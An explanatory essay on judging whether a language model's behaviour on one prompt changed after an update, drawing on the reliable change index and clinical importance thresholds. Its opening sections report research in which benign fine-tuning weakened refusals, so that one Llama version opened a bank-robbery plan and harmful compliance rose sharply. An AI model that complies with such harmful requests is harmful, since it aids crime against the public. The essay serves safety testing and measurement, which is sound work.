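# Deciding whether a model's behavior on a single prompt has changed after an update

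## What it means for behavior on one prompt to change

Developers often update large language models by training them on new data, adapting them to a customer, or replacing them with a successor. After an update, safety testers commonly send the new version the prompts they sent the old one and compare the answers. Some answers will differ, and deciding whether a difference on a single prompt means the model has changed is a measurement problem similar to the one doctors and clinical psychologists face when a patient's score changes between two visits. The difference may come from the update, but it may also come from randomness in how the model picks each token (a small piece of text), a grading error, or the luck of one training run.

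In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, for instructions on how to rob a bank, giving each version one try. The original model answered, "I can't fulfill that request." The second version had been fine-tuned, or trained a little further, on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. It opened its reply with a numbered plan for the heist. The third, fine-tuned for just as long on grade-school math problems, still refused.

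The researchers chose the bank robbery request to illustrate a pattern that is not in doubt. The original model complied with 0.7% of their harmful test requests; after fine-tuning on Alpaca or either of two similar datasets, it complied with 34% to 59%. But these rates are averages over 288 requests. For the bank robbery request alone, there are two answers, one from before the update and one from after, and it is not obvious how much they establish.

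### Draws and the compliance rate

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Together, these steps give every possible response a probability. The output distribution is the full set of these probabilities for one prompt under fixed settings. Each response a tester reads is one sample from this distribution, called a draw.

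A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the model's token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so lowering the temperature makes the most probable token even more probable. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 75% and 25% at temperature 1 have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Cao and colleagues used greedy decoding. Sheng and Lu (2026) also used it in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* because they wanted answers that anyone could reproduce.

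Greedy decoding removes most of the randomness, but not all of it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, recorded labels that flipped between repeats even at temperature zero. Greedy decoding can also change the probability of a correct answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers the simplest case, a true-or-false question that the model answers in one token. If the model's probability of answering correctly would otherwise be above one half, it always answers correctly at temperature zero, and if below one half, it never does.

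The two bank-robbery replies differ from their first token, which is "I" in one and "1" in the other. Suppose these were the only possible first tokens. If fine-tuning had lowered the probability of the refusing token from 51% to 49%, greedy decoding would have produced the flip that Cao and colleagues saw. It would have shown no change if the probability had fallen from 95% to 55%, a far bigger shift. Greedy decoding can also bias averages. In another of Miller's examples, the questions' success probabilities range evenly from one third to 1, and the average score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature zero. Miller advises testers not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise, unless they mean to study the model at low temperature.

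A judge, either a person or another model, also has to label each response. Cao and colleagues used two models, which agreed on whether the answer complied for 98.7% of the answers from one large group of fine-tunes. The tester must decide what counts as compliance. Larsen sorts responses into refusals, partial answers and compliance, and counts only the last group as compliance. A tester who includes partial answers will get a higher compliance rate from the same responses.

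Given a rule for labeling responses, the compliance rate p is the probability that a sampled response does what a harmful prompt asks. It is defined for one model, one prompt and one setting. The natural estimate of p is the share of sampled responses that comply. Larsen computes this share for each prompt from 20 responses, but they span four temperatures, so the result averages over four output distributions.

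How far the estimate is likely to stray from p follows from elementary statistics. Score each draw 1 if it complies and 0 if it does not. A single score has variance p(1 − p), and averaging K independent draws divides the variance by K. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / K )

Miller gives the same formula for the share of correct answers across many questions, and shows separately that taking K draws on one question divides that question's random variance by K. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many draws. At p = 0.1, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points with ten draws, nearly as large as the rate itself, and 3 points with a hundred. At p = 0.5, it is 16 points with ten draws and 5 with a hundred.

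The standard error formula depends on p, which is unknown, so testers substitute their estimate. This can understate the uncertainty. If the model refuses in all ten draws, the estimated compliance rate is zero and so is the calculated standard error, even though a model with a true compliance rate of 10% would refuse ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

Suppose the model has not changed, and a tester takes one draw on Monday and another on Tuesday. The two disagree if the first refuses and the second complies, which has probability (1 − p)p, or if the first complies and the second refuses, which has probability p(1 − p). The total probability of disagreement is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.1 and 50% at p = 0.5. A refusal followed by compliance, the order that alarms a tester, accounts for half of this probability, so an unchanged model produces it 9% of the time at p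 = 0.1 and 25% of the time at p = 0.5.

A tester can just as easily make the opposite mistake and miss a real change. If an update raises the compliance rate from 2% to 30%, which most people would call serious, a single draw from each version shows refusal and then compliance only 29% of the time. Usually both draws are refusals, so the tester sees no change.

### Why testers compare versions prompt by prompt

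Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces this noise, but it can hide changes on single prompts because gains and losses cancel. If the old and new models each comply with 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts, the 50 may be the same for both, or the two sets may have no prompt in common, in which case behavior has changed on 100 prompts while the compliance rate has stayed at 5%.

People who maintained machine-learning systems knew of this problem before large language models came into use. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines the churn between two versions of a classifier as the percentage of cases on which their predictions differ. Its example is a classifier whose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. At best, the new version keeps every correct answer and fixes 1% of cases, for a churn of 1%. At worst, it fixes 10% and breaks 9%, for a churn of 19%. High churn disorients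 users and makes an improvement harder to prove. Proving this one takes ten labeled differences at 1% churn and almost 1,000 at 19%.

Churn counts both repairs and breakages. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) called the breakages negative flips, meaning cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They had in mind cases like photo software that starts to mislabel old pictures after an upgrade, which feels like a step backward even if the total number of errors has dropped. On a harmful prompt, a negative flip is a refusal that turns into compliance. Published rates can't always be compared directly, because Yan and colleagues divide the number of flips by all test cases, whereas Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old model got right. If the old model got 600 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 30 of those wrong, the rate is 3%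 by the first definition and 5% by the second.

Language models show the same pattern. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five OpenAI models label comments as toxic or not and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% still made at least one correct prediction wrong. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, sorted the outcomes for each item into four kinds: both versions right, both wrong, only the new version right, and only the old version right. They argued that even a change from one wrong answer to another can hurt users, since people learn to work around mistakes they expect.

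The latest work applies this method of counting to prompt edits, with the model held fixed. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) count recoveries (wrong to right) and regressions (right to wrong). The net change is recoveries minus regressions, and churn is their sum. On 49 questions about the law of hearsay, revised instructions led GPT-4o-mini to gain eight correct answers and lose nine, so accuracy fell by one question although 17 outcomes changed.

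Mitra and Mahmud also ran one unchanged prompt twice at temperature zero on 42 items from an instruction-following test, and one outcome changed. Editing another prompt, which had started from different wording, changed ten outcomes on the same items. The repeat run is a small same-model comparison, meaning two separate batches of draws from one unchanged model, and it provides a baseline for judging how much of the churn is noise.

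Such a baseline matters more for churn than for an average, because random gains and losses tend to cancel in an average but add up in churn. If the same model answers 1,000 prompts once in each of two rounds, and its compliance rate on each prompt is 10%, the overall rate will barely change between rounds. But by the 2p(1 − p) rule, the model's behavior will switch between complying and not complying on about 180 prompts, and about 90 of those switches will look like negative flips. A tester who read those 90 transcripts after an update would find each one convincing evidence of a regression.

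Flips do not seem to be mostly noise. Ma and colleagues ran the model 20 times on each input at temperature 0.7 to estimate how stable its answer was. In 63.8% of the regressions, all 20 runs had given the same label, so the model does not appear to have been close to choosing another one. They still thought it hopeless to treat every item as a separate test, because so many break, and proposed testing groups of similar items. That seems right for an application that classifies comments. It seems less suitable for safety testing, where one request may be dangerous enough to need its own verdict, regardless of the results on similar requests.

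### Three questions about one prompt

The two bank-robbery answers leave three questions open, and settling one of them does not settle the others.

**Do the two checkpoints differ on this prompt?** A checkpoint is the particular set of model weights under test, so the question is whether two fixed sets of weights have different compliance rates at the same settings. Sampling more answers from each can measure the difference as precisely as needed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation among a model's answers to a fixed question "prediction noise" and the variation from having picked one set of questions over another "data noise". With only one prompt of interest, there is no data noise, and averaging over more answers reduces the prediction noise. The clinical counterpart is the reliable change index, which tests whether a patient's change exceeds measurement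 error. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applies it to language models. In the bank-robbery case, the checkpoints very probably differ under greedy decoding, but two greedy answers cannot show how far apart their rates are at the temperatures people use.

A detectable difference may not be large enough to matter. With 10,000 draws from each checkpoint, a tester could almost surely tell a compliance rate of 2% from one of 3%. Whether that extra point justifies holding back a release depends on what the prompt asks for and how many people will send it, not on the number of draws. Medical researchers tie their thresholds to an outside judgment, such as patients' reports of whether they feel better. Safety testing has few settled equivalents. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened when compliance across all their harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, but they note that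 they use this threshold only to label two groups of models.

Running the same update again might not produce the same change on a prompt, because the result of training depends partly on hardware and on a random seed (a number that fixes, for instance, the order of the examples). Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. Cao and colleagues ran each of their recipes with three seeds, and the checkpoints differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds crossed the 10-point line and others did not. Since these figures average over many requests, the variation on any one prompt may well be larger.

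One of those three runs produced the heist plan. A company about to release that run's checkpoint can ignore the other two runs, because its users will only encounter that checkpoint. Anyone claiming that training on Alpaca makes the model answer this request also needs the other two runs, and more samples from the same checkpoint can't replace them.

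## How the reliable change index works and when it misleads

Psychotherapy trials usually report averages, which can show that treated patients did better than untreated ones, but not which patients improved or whether any got well. In 1984 the psychologists Jacobson, Follette and Revenstorf proposed a way to classify patients individually, which included the reliable change index to account for measurement error. *Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) set out the version used today.

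### From true scores to a threshold

The index comes from classical test theory, which splits every score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a person would get over endless repeats of the test under the same conditions. The error is whatever pushed one score above or below that average, such as a misread question or a bad night's sleep. The theory assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score or to each other. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), even when the scores are lopsided. That assumption suits a long questionnaire better than a single yes-or-no result.

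Nobody can see the error in one person's score, but researchers can estimate how large errors typically are across a group. Since errors have no connection with true scores, the two variances add up:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

Reliability, r, is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between people. Errors account for the remaining share, 1 − r. If SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores, the variance of the errors is SD² × (1 − r), and its square root is the standard error of measurement:

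standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)

Researchers can estimate r by testing a group twice within a period too short for anyone to change. Only the true scores are common to both tests, so the correlation between the two sets of scores equals r.

Now take one person's second score and subtract the first. If the person has not changed, the true scores cancel, and what remains is the difference between two errors. The variances of independent errors add even when one error is subtracted from the other, so this difference has twice the variance of a single error:

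standard error of the difference = √2 × standard error of measurement

The reliable change index is the change in score divided by this standard error. For a person who has not changed, it falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. By convention, a value outside that range counts as a reliable change, for better or worse. Blampied labels everything inside the range "indeterminate", since a small index does not show that a person stayed the same. Clinicians often multiply the standard error of the difference by 1.96 to get the smallest reliable change in points. The literature uses the name "reliable change index" for both numbers.

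The 1984 formula lacked the √2 and divided the change by the standard error of measurement alone. In 1986, Christensen and Mendoza showed why that was wrong. Peipert, Cella and Hays (2024) explain in *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* that the old formula described how far one observed score differs from a known true score. But a clinician doesn't know the patient's true score at the start, and the first score also contains error, which the formula left out. With the old formula, a patient who hadn't changed had about a 17% chance of passing the 1.96 threshold instead of the intended 5%.

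### A patient who changed but did not recover

Jacobson and Truax illustrate the method with an invented questionnaire on which higher scores mean better health. It has a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. A patient scores 32.5 before therapy and 47.5 after.

standard error of measurement = 7.5 × √(1 − 0.80) = 3.35

standard error of the difference = √2 × 3.35 = 4.74

reliable change index = (47.5 − 32.5) / 4.74 = 3.16

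The index is well above 1.96, so the patient has reliably improved. Any gain of more than 9.3 points would have been enough.

Whether the patient has recovered is a separate matter, and Jacobson and Truax offer three cutoffs for it. In their example, people with the disorder average 40 and healthy people average 60, with a standard deviation of 7.5 in both groups. Cutoff *a* lies two standard deviations above the average of the people with the disorder, at 55. Cutoff *b* lies two standard deviations below the healthy average, at 45. Cutoff *c* lies midway between the averages, at 50. (If the groups had different standard deviations, *c* would lie the same number of standard deviations from each average.)

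The patient's final score of 47.5 passes *b* but not *c* or *a*. Jacobson and Truax prefer *c* when the two groups overlap, as they do here, because a score above it is more likely to come from the healthy group. If the groups did not overlap, they would use *b*, and if nobody had tested healthy people, only *a* would be available. By their preferred standard, this patient changed reliably but did not recover.

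They also applied the method to 30 real couples who had been through marital therapy. On a questionnaire about marital satisfaction, measurement error could explain changes of up to 9.83 points. They classed 33% of the couples as recovered and another 30% as reliably improved but not recovered. The remaining 37% had not improved or had got worse. They chose cutoff *a* for this questionnaire because the healthy norms came from a cross-section of married people, some of them unhappily married.

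The final score also contains error, so a couple can land on the wrong side of a cutoff by chance. Fourteen of the 30 couples had final scores within about 10 points of the cutoff. When Jacobson and Truax set these aside as uncertain, 20% of the couples had recovered, 33% were unchanged or worse, and 47% had no clear classification. That is a lot of uncertainty for a method meant to classify individuals, even with a questionnaire that researchers considered good enough for a clinical trial.

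### An error size borrowed from other people

In the worked example, the patient filled in the questionnaire once before therapy and once after. Two scores are not enough to estimate how much this patient's scores vary when nothing has changed, so the standard deviation and reliability used to calculate the standard error both come from other people's scores.

The psychologist Andrew McAleavey argues in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* (2021) that the index is the best available method in only a few situations. An example in the *Supplement to* that article (2023) shows how the index uses other people's measurements to estimate the error in one person's. A boy named Mac measures 98 cm one month and 99 cm the next, and nobody can tell from these two numbers whether he grew. One solution is to measure eight of his classmates twice on the same day. Their repeat measurements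 differ by at most 1 cm, which gives a standard error of measurement of 0.5 cm. The smallest reliable change is then 1.39 cm, so Mac's 1 cm difference does not count as reliable.

The other solution is to measure Mac five times on each occasion, which makes the classmates' measurements unnecessary. In the invented data, his average rises from 97.4 to 99.6 cm, and the standard error of the difference, calculated from his own repeats, is 0.35 cm. A standard test of the two averages gives a p-value of 0.0002. If he had not grown, a difference at least this large would occur in only 2 of every 10,000 comparisons. A rise of 1.2 cm would still have given a p-value below 0.01.

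Clinicians estimate measurement error from other data because they usually cannot measure it by repeating a test on the same patient. A patient who has just answered nine questions about depression will remember the answers if asked again five minutes later. A language model can answer the same prompt a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers.

The borrowed reliability figure has to suit the patient, and researchers disagree about which kind to use. Jacobson and Truax used test-retest reliability, the correlation between two administrations of the test. Many later users have substituted internal consistency, usually Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely a person's answers to different questions agree within one sitting. Alpha is convenient because it requires only one sitting. But if a headache lowers all of a person's answers on Tuesday, those answers still agree with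 each other, so alpha can miss errors that matter when comparing Tuesday's score with one from three months later.

According to Blampied, McAleavey would accept only test-retest reliability over short intervals. Blampied objects that many scales lack such a figure and that the published figures are flawed. The usual correlation coefficient, for instance, does not change if everyone's score rises by five points between tests. A long interval creates the opposite problem, because real changes during it lower the correlation and are then counted as measurement error. The choice of reliability figure can easily determine whether a change counts as reliable. With the worked example's standard deviation of 7.5, the smallest reliable change is 6.6 points at a reliability of 0.90 and 11.4 points at 0.70.

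The borrowed group can also be too small. In simulations reported in *Improving the Reliability of the Reliable Change Index*, thresholds calculated from samples of fewer than 30 people were typically too inaccurate, and only samples of more than 100 were comfortably large enough. Small errors in the reliability sometimes changed the threshold a lot.

Evans (2025) makes a more basic objection in *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)*, arguing that the standard deviation in the formula should come from the dataset being analysed, so applying a published threshold to a clinic with a different spread of scores contradicts the logic of the index. Evans simulated 20,000 people who did not change, on a measure with a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.80, which makes the smallest reliable change 1.24. He then drew samples and removed the lowest quarter and the highest tenth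 of first scores, much as a clinic might turn away some applicants and refer others elsewhere. This reduced the standard deviation of the first scores to about 0.53 and the threshold recalculated from it to about 0.65.

The simulation seems to me to count against Evans's advice.

The standard deviation of the changes fell only from 0.63 to 0.60, because removing people leaves the measurement errors much as they were. About 28% of these unchanged people would appear to have changed under the recalculated threshold, compared with about 4% under the original. The error comes from combining one group's standard deviation with another group's reliability.

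Where the data exist, researchers can avoid both ingredients by directly using the standard deviation of the changes observed in a reference group (Murray, Vollmer and colleagues, 2021, *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research*). For language models, a same-model comparison provides those changes.

### One error size for everyone

The index applies the same error size to every patient, even when the group used to estimate it is well chosen. Murray and colleagues point out that a test is rarely equally precise for everyone. For example, a memory test for dementia may contain many questions that people with mild symptoms all answer correctly, so it distinguishes poorly between those people.

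Item response theory addresses this by modeling each question separately. In a common version for questions with two possible results, the probability that a person answers correctly is

P(correct) = e^(α(θ − β)) / (1 + e^(α(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's ability, β is the difficulty of the question, and α reflects how sharply the question separates people of different ability. When θ equals β, the probability is one half, and this is where the answer is most informative. If a question is far too easy or far too hard for someone, the answer is nearly certain in advance and reveals little. The model can therefore attach a separate standard error to each score, and the change is divided by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), with one error for each occasion.

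Hays, Spritzer and Reise (2021), in *Using Item Response Theory to Identify Responders to Treatment*, compared the two methods on 1,834 patients with chronic back or neck pain, tested three months apart on four questions about physical function. The ordinary index classed 173 patients as worse and 236 as better. Under item response theory, only 27% of the first group and 38% of the second kept that classification. One patient's score had dropped by 13.7 points. With a fixed standard error of measurement of 2.6, the index was 3.7, far past the threshold. But the patient's first score was much less precise than the second, with standard errors of 6.6 and 2.6. Using these standard errors lowered the index to 1.93, just below the threshold.

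Uneven precision explains only part of this disagreement. The errors from item response theory averaged about 3.6 points, against 2.6 for the fixed error, so the newer method was stricter overall. Hays and colleagues also mention an earlier simulation in which the classical method did better on scales of fewer than 20 questions. They dispute that result, arguing that a raw score only approximates what the fuller model estimates. Still, the objection to a fixed error seems hard to answer, and it also applies to compliance rates, whose standard error depends on the rate.

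### Practice and regression to the mean

Besides random error, practice can change a score even when the person has stayed the same. People often do better on a cognitive test the second time because they remember some of the questions or have worked out a strategy. Murray and colleagues cite a study that found such practice effects on seven of nine cognitive tests when people retook them a week later. Alternative versions of a test reduce this effect but don't remove it, because a strategy also works on new questions.

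The simplest remedy is to subtract the average gain of a healthy group that took the test twice from the patient's change in score. In an example from Murray and colleagues, the healthy group gains 2 points, while a patient drops from 9 to 8. The corrected change is −3, well beyond the test's threshold of about 1.7 points. The uncorrected change of −1 is within the threshold and would have looked like noise.

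Regression to the mean is harder to spot. A very low score usually reflects both a low true score and some bad luck, and the bad luck does not carry over to the next test. The second score therefore tends to be closer to the group's average, even without treatment. In Evans's simulation, where nobody's true score changed, the correlation between first score and change was −0.32, so people who started low tended to rise and those who started high tended to fall.

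Jacobson and Truax give a formula that allows for this when estimating a true score:

estimated true score = r × observed score + (1 − r) × group average

For the patient in the worked example, it gives 0.80 × 32.5 + 0.20 × 40 = 34, so the patient's score would have been expected to rise by 1.5 points even without therapy. That is small next to a gain of 15 points, but the expected shift is larger for patients with more extreme scores. Someone from the same group who starts at 25 and does not change has about an 8% chance of being classed as reliably improved and a 0.3% chance of being classed as reliably worse. The false alarm rate across the whole group is still 5%, but among people who start with the worst scores, nearly all the false alarms are counted as improvements. Because many people seek therapy when they feel worst, this error makes therapy look more effective than it is.

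Testers of language models can make the same mistake. If they pick the prompts with the highest compliance rates in a small batch of draws and then sample those prompts again, the rates will tend to fall even if the model hasn't changed.

Murray and colleagues describe versions of the index that correct for both practice and regression to the mean. Researchers test a reference group twice and fit a regression that predicts the second score from the first. They then subtract the predicted second score from the patient's actual one and divide the difference by the regression's standard error. In the worked example, if the reference group's average and spread stay the same, the prediction is 34 and its standard error is 4.5. The index becomes (47.5 − 34) / 4.5 = 3.0, slightly below the original 3.16. The regression can also include age, education and the time between tests, and it can account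 for practice helping some people more than others. But this method needs a suitable reference group, which may be even harder to find than a suitable reliability figure.

### What passing the threshold is worth

The index misses many real changes even when the error size is right and nothing systematic has shifted the scores. McAleavey's supplement uses the PHQ-9 as an example, a nine-question depression questionnaire with a published threshold of 5.2 points. A patient whose true score drops by 5 points passes the threshold only 48% of the time. The chance is 21% for a drop of 3 points, and it doesn't exceed 80% until the drop reaches 8 points.

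Changes that pass the threshold tend to look larger than they are. If a patient's true change equals one standard error of the difference, the chance of passing is 17%, and the observed change among those who pass averages 2.5 times the true one. In Jacobson and Truax's example, such a patient truly gained 4.7 points. Passing requires an observed gain of more than 9.3 points, so the patient passes only if measurement error inflates the gain, and the average observed gain among those who pass is nearly 12. At the next visit, the score will probably fall because the error is unlikely to be as large again. A clinician who trusted the first result may then look for the cause of a relapse that never happened.

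The supplement also simulates 50,000 people who improve by 5 points on average, with wide variation between them. Errors exaggerated the improvement by an average of 5.4 points among people classed as reliably improved, and the decline by an average of 7.9 points among those classed as reliably worse. Deterioration was less common in this population, so error made up a larger part of the apparent change in people classed as worse.

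An alternative suggested in the supplement is to report the probability that the true change is in the same direction as the observed one. A 2-point drop on the PHQ-9 is far from reliable by the usual standard, but it gives a 77% probability that the patient really improved. When there has been some true change, trusting the observed direction is right more often than using the index, because the index is often inconclusive. This advantage disappears if many people have not changed at all, since every chance movement then counts as a change. The 77% figure also assumes that improvement and deterioration were equally plausible before the scores were seen, which is false in many settings.

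In *Likely change indexes do not always index likely change*, Terluin (2022) addresses this problem of base rates, meaning how common real change is among the people tested. An index above 1.96 means that a change this large would be unusual if the patient had stayed the same, not that the patient has a 95% chance of having changed. In Terluin's simulation, as Peipert and colleagues report it, patients who passed the 5% threshold had a 97% chance of true improvement when half of all patients had truly changed and reliability was 0.90. The chance was 77% when a tenth had truly changed and reliability was 0.70.

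Both conditions differ between those two results, so the drop from 97% to 77% can't be attributed to the base rate alone. To isolate the base rate's effect, suppose that 48% of the patients who truly improved pass the threshold, as with a 5-point drop on the PHQ-9, and that 2.5% of unchanged patients pass it in the same direction by chance. If 500 of 1,000 patients have improved and the rest are unchanged, 240 pass correctly and about 12 pass by chance, so 95% of the apparent improvements are real. That figure falls to 68% if 100 patients have improved, and to 16% if only 10 have. An update that leaves a model's behavior unchanged on nearly every prompt resembles the last case, so most of the prompts that pass such a test would be false alarms.

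Terluin was criticizing a proposal by Peipert and colleagues to relax the threshold so that the index would miss fewer real changes. They had suggested replacing the critical value of 1.96 with 0.994 or 0.674, which correspond to confidence levels of 68% and 50%. At the 68% level, the chance of true improvement in Terluin's two settings was 87% and 48%. Peipert, Cella and Hays (2023) replied in *Minimally important changes do not always reflect minimally important change* that a chance above 70% would be good enough for many purposes, and they blamed the poor results on low reliability. They argued that nobody should use an unreliable questionnaire to judge individuals. Their 2024 paper therefore does not recommend any threshold for a test with a reliability of about 0.70 if the user has little tolerance for chance results.

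A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real changes, and whatever the threshold, you still need to know how common real change is. Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake.

Blampied knows most of these objections and still recommends keeping the index. One reason is that it makes no sense to call a change clinically important before establishing that there was a change. Another is that psychology relies heavily on group averages, and the index brings attention back to individual patients. It is also easy to calculate, and several comparisons have found that more complicated methods often give similar results. None of the many proposed replacements has been generally accepted. Researchers who use the index also have a reason to improve their tests, because when a test is unreliable, a patient's score must change a lot before the index counts the change as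 real.

Blampied defends the index, but with conditions. Blampied says users should choose another version if practice affects the scores, and a more lenient threshold where few patients could be expected to reach 1.96, as in degenerative disease. They should also report the exact formula, the source of the standard deviation and the kind of reliability, since these choices can change the conclusion about the same patient. And no one should end a patient's therapy or declare the patient fit for work based on the index alone.

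## How medicine decides what size of change matters

A bathroom scale accurate to ten grams could reliably detect a fifty-gram weight loss, but almost nobody would consider that loss important. The reliable change index counts smaller changes as reliable when the test is more precise, but it cannot show whether a change is important, because its formula contains only scores and their errors.

De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, therefore distinguish the smallest change a test can detect from the smallest change that is important. Lee, Peipert and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying meaningful change on PROMIS short forms in cancer patients*, show how often a change is detectable but not important. More than 1,000 patients filled in short questionnaires about symptoms such as fatigue and anxiety, then repeated them six weeks later. By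 the ordinary index, 22% to 66% of patients changed reliably, depending on the symptom. The researchers counted a change as meaningful if the patient's answer to a single five-level question about the same symptom moved by at least one level. Of the patients who changed reliably, 62% to 83% also changed meaningfully. The index alone would have counted the rest as well, though some of them may have felt a difference too small to register on a five-level question.

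### The minimal important difference

In 1989 Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt proposed the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that a patient would see as important and that would lead to a change in the patient's care. Later researchers often dropped the word "clinically" to emphasize the patient's view. Other names for much the same importance threshold include "minimal important change" and "meaningful within-patient change".

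Patients disagree about what counts as important, so a single threshold has to be some kind of average. Terwee, Peipert and colleagues (2020), in *Smallest Detectable Change (SDC) and Minimal Important Change (MIC) of PROMIS instruments*, define the minimal important change as the smallest change that patients consider important "on average". Clinicians then apply this group-based number to individual patients, as they do with the reliable change index.

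### How an anchor study works

An eight-point gain on a questionnaire is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers compare it with an anchor, an outside judgment or outcome that is easier to understand.

Patients fill in the questionnaire at two visits, and at the second they also answer a question about how much they have changed. In *Measurement properties of pulmonary function measurement and patient-reported outcome measures*, a study of people with broken ribs, patients compared their chest complaints with those at the previous visit for one question, choosing from five answers that ranged from "much better" to "much worse".

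The researchers next check that the answers are related to the changes in scores. The rib study required a rank correlation above 0.29 between the two. (A rank correlation is 1 when both put patients in exactly the same order, and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) If the anchor passes this check, the researchers use the score changes of patients who said they were "slightly better" to set a threshold.

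The simplest way to do this is the mean-change method, which takes the average score change in the slightly improved group. Another method is to find the cutoff that best separates improved patients from unchanged ones. For each possible cutoff, researchers calculate the sensitivity (the share of improved patients who reach it) and the specificity (the share of unchanged patients who fall short of it). They then choose the cutoff that best balances the two.

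These methods can give different thresholds. Suppose unchanged patients gain 2 points on average and slightly improved patients gain 10, with changes in both groups normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8. The mean-change method sets the threshold at 10, which excludes 84% of the unchanged patients but also misses half of the slightly improved ones. The best separating cutoff is 6, midway between the averages, where sensitivity and specificity are both 69%. The mean describes a typical slightly improved patient, but the separating cutoff seems better for classifying individuals if missing an improvement is about as bad as wrongly reporting one.

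*Responsiveness and minimal important change of the Norwegian version* gives a cutoff of the second kind, based on 50 people with shoulder pain who filled in an arm-disability questionnaire called the DASH. The cutoff that best separated improved from unchanged patients was 4.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but 23% of the patients who said they had improved fell below it, and 31% of those who said they had not changed exceeded it.

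### An example from rheumatoid arthritis

*Meaningful score changes for SF-36v2, FACIT-fatigue, and RASIQ in rheumatoid arthritis* (Rendas-Baum, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used the mean-change method on data from trials of an experimental antibody. One of its measures was the physical functioning scale of the SF-36v2, a widely used health survey. The scale runs from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

At each visit, patients had rated the activity of their arthritis from 0 (very well) to 100 (very poor). The trials had not asked them directly how much they had changed, so the researchers used the change in this rating as the anchor. Following earlier research, they counted a drop of 18 points or more as a meaningful improvement. The correlation between the change in the rating and the change in physical functioning was −0.44. It was negative because a lower rating is better, and its size exceeded the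 researchers' minimum of 0.30.

After 24 weeks, 120 patients had improved by the anchor's standard. Their physical functioning had risen by an average of 24.5 points (95% confidence interval 21.1 to 28.0), so 24.5 became the threshold. That is probably too high, because the mean-change method is meant for patients who improved a little, and this group included everyone whose rating fell by at least 18 points, even those whose arthritis had improved enormously. Rendas-Baum and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

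The sensitivity and specificity labels on their accuracy figures may well be switched. They report a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 56% for this threshold, and they conclude from such figures that their thresholds are good at identifying improved patients but also let in many who did not improve. Yet a threshold set at the average of the improved group should catch only about half of that group, unless a few very bad results pull the average down. Across all the scales, the figures near one half are those labeled specificity, which range from 43% to 62%. If the labels are switched, the thresholds miss many improved patients and correctly exclude most of the others, as one would expect from thresholds this high.

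The table compares the anchor thresholds for four of the survey's scales with two quantities based on the scores alone. Rendas-Baum and colleagues calculated the smallest reliable change at 80% confidence, and the last column shows it converted to the usual 95%.

| Scale | Correlation with anchor (sign ignored) | Anchor threshold | Half a standard deviation | Smallest reliable change, 80% | Smallest reliable change, 95% |
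|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical functioning | 0.44 | 24.5 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 19 |
| Bodily pain | 0.48 | 25.4 | 7.6 | 11.1 | 17 |
| Social functioning | 0.30 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 19.7 | 30 |
| General health | 0.29 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 16.7 | 26 |

The threshold also depends on the choice of anchor. For a newer questionnaire's joint pain scale, also scored from 0 to 100, four anchors gave thresholds ranging from 21.7 to 32.7 points. A patient whose pain score fell by 27 points would have improved meaningfully according to two of the anchors but not the other two.

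### Rules that use only the spread of scores

An anchor study takes a lot of work. One popular shortcut is to treat half a standard deviation of the scores as the smallest important change, and another is to use one standard error of measurement. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation times the square root of 1 minus the reliability, so the two rules give the same threshold when the reliability is 0.75.

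Neither rule involves asking patients what change matters to them. If a trial admits only people with severe disease, their scores will be less spread out, and the half-standard-deviation threshold will shrink even though no patient has changed their mind about what matters. Under the other rule, making a questionnaire more reliable would lower the amount of improvement counted as important to patients, because it reduces the standard error of measurement. De Vet and colleagues point out that some of these rules concern detectable change, and prefer anchors for deciding what is important.

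A threshold can also stay in use after the reason for choosing it no longer applies. Earlier arthritis trials had counted a gain of 5 points on any of the survey's eight scales as meaningful, about a fifth of the new threshold for physical functioning. Rendas-Baum and colleagues suspect that the 5 came from another way of scoring the survey, in which the standard deviation is 10 and half of it is 5. In their own data, half a standard deviation for physical functioning was 9.8 points on the 0-to-100 version, so the old threshold may be wrong even by the half-standard-deviation rule used to set it.

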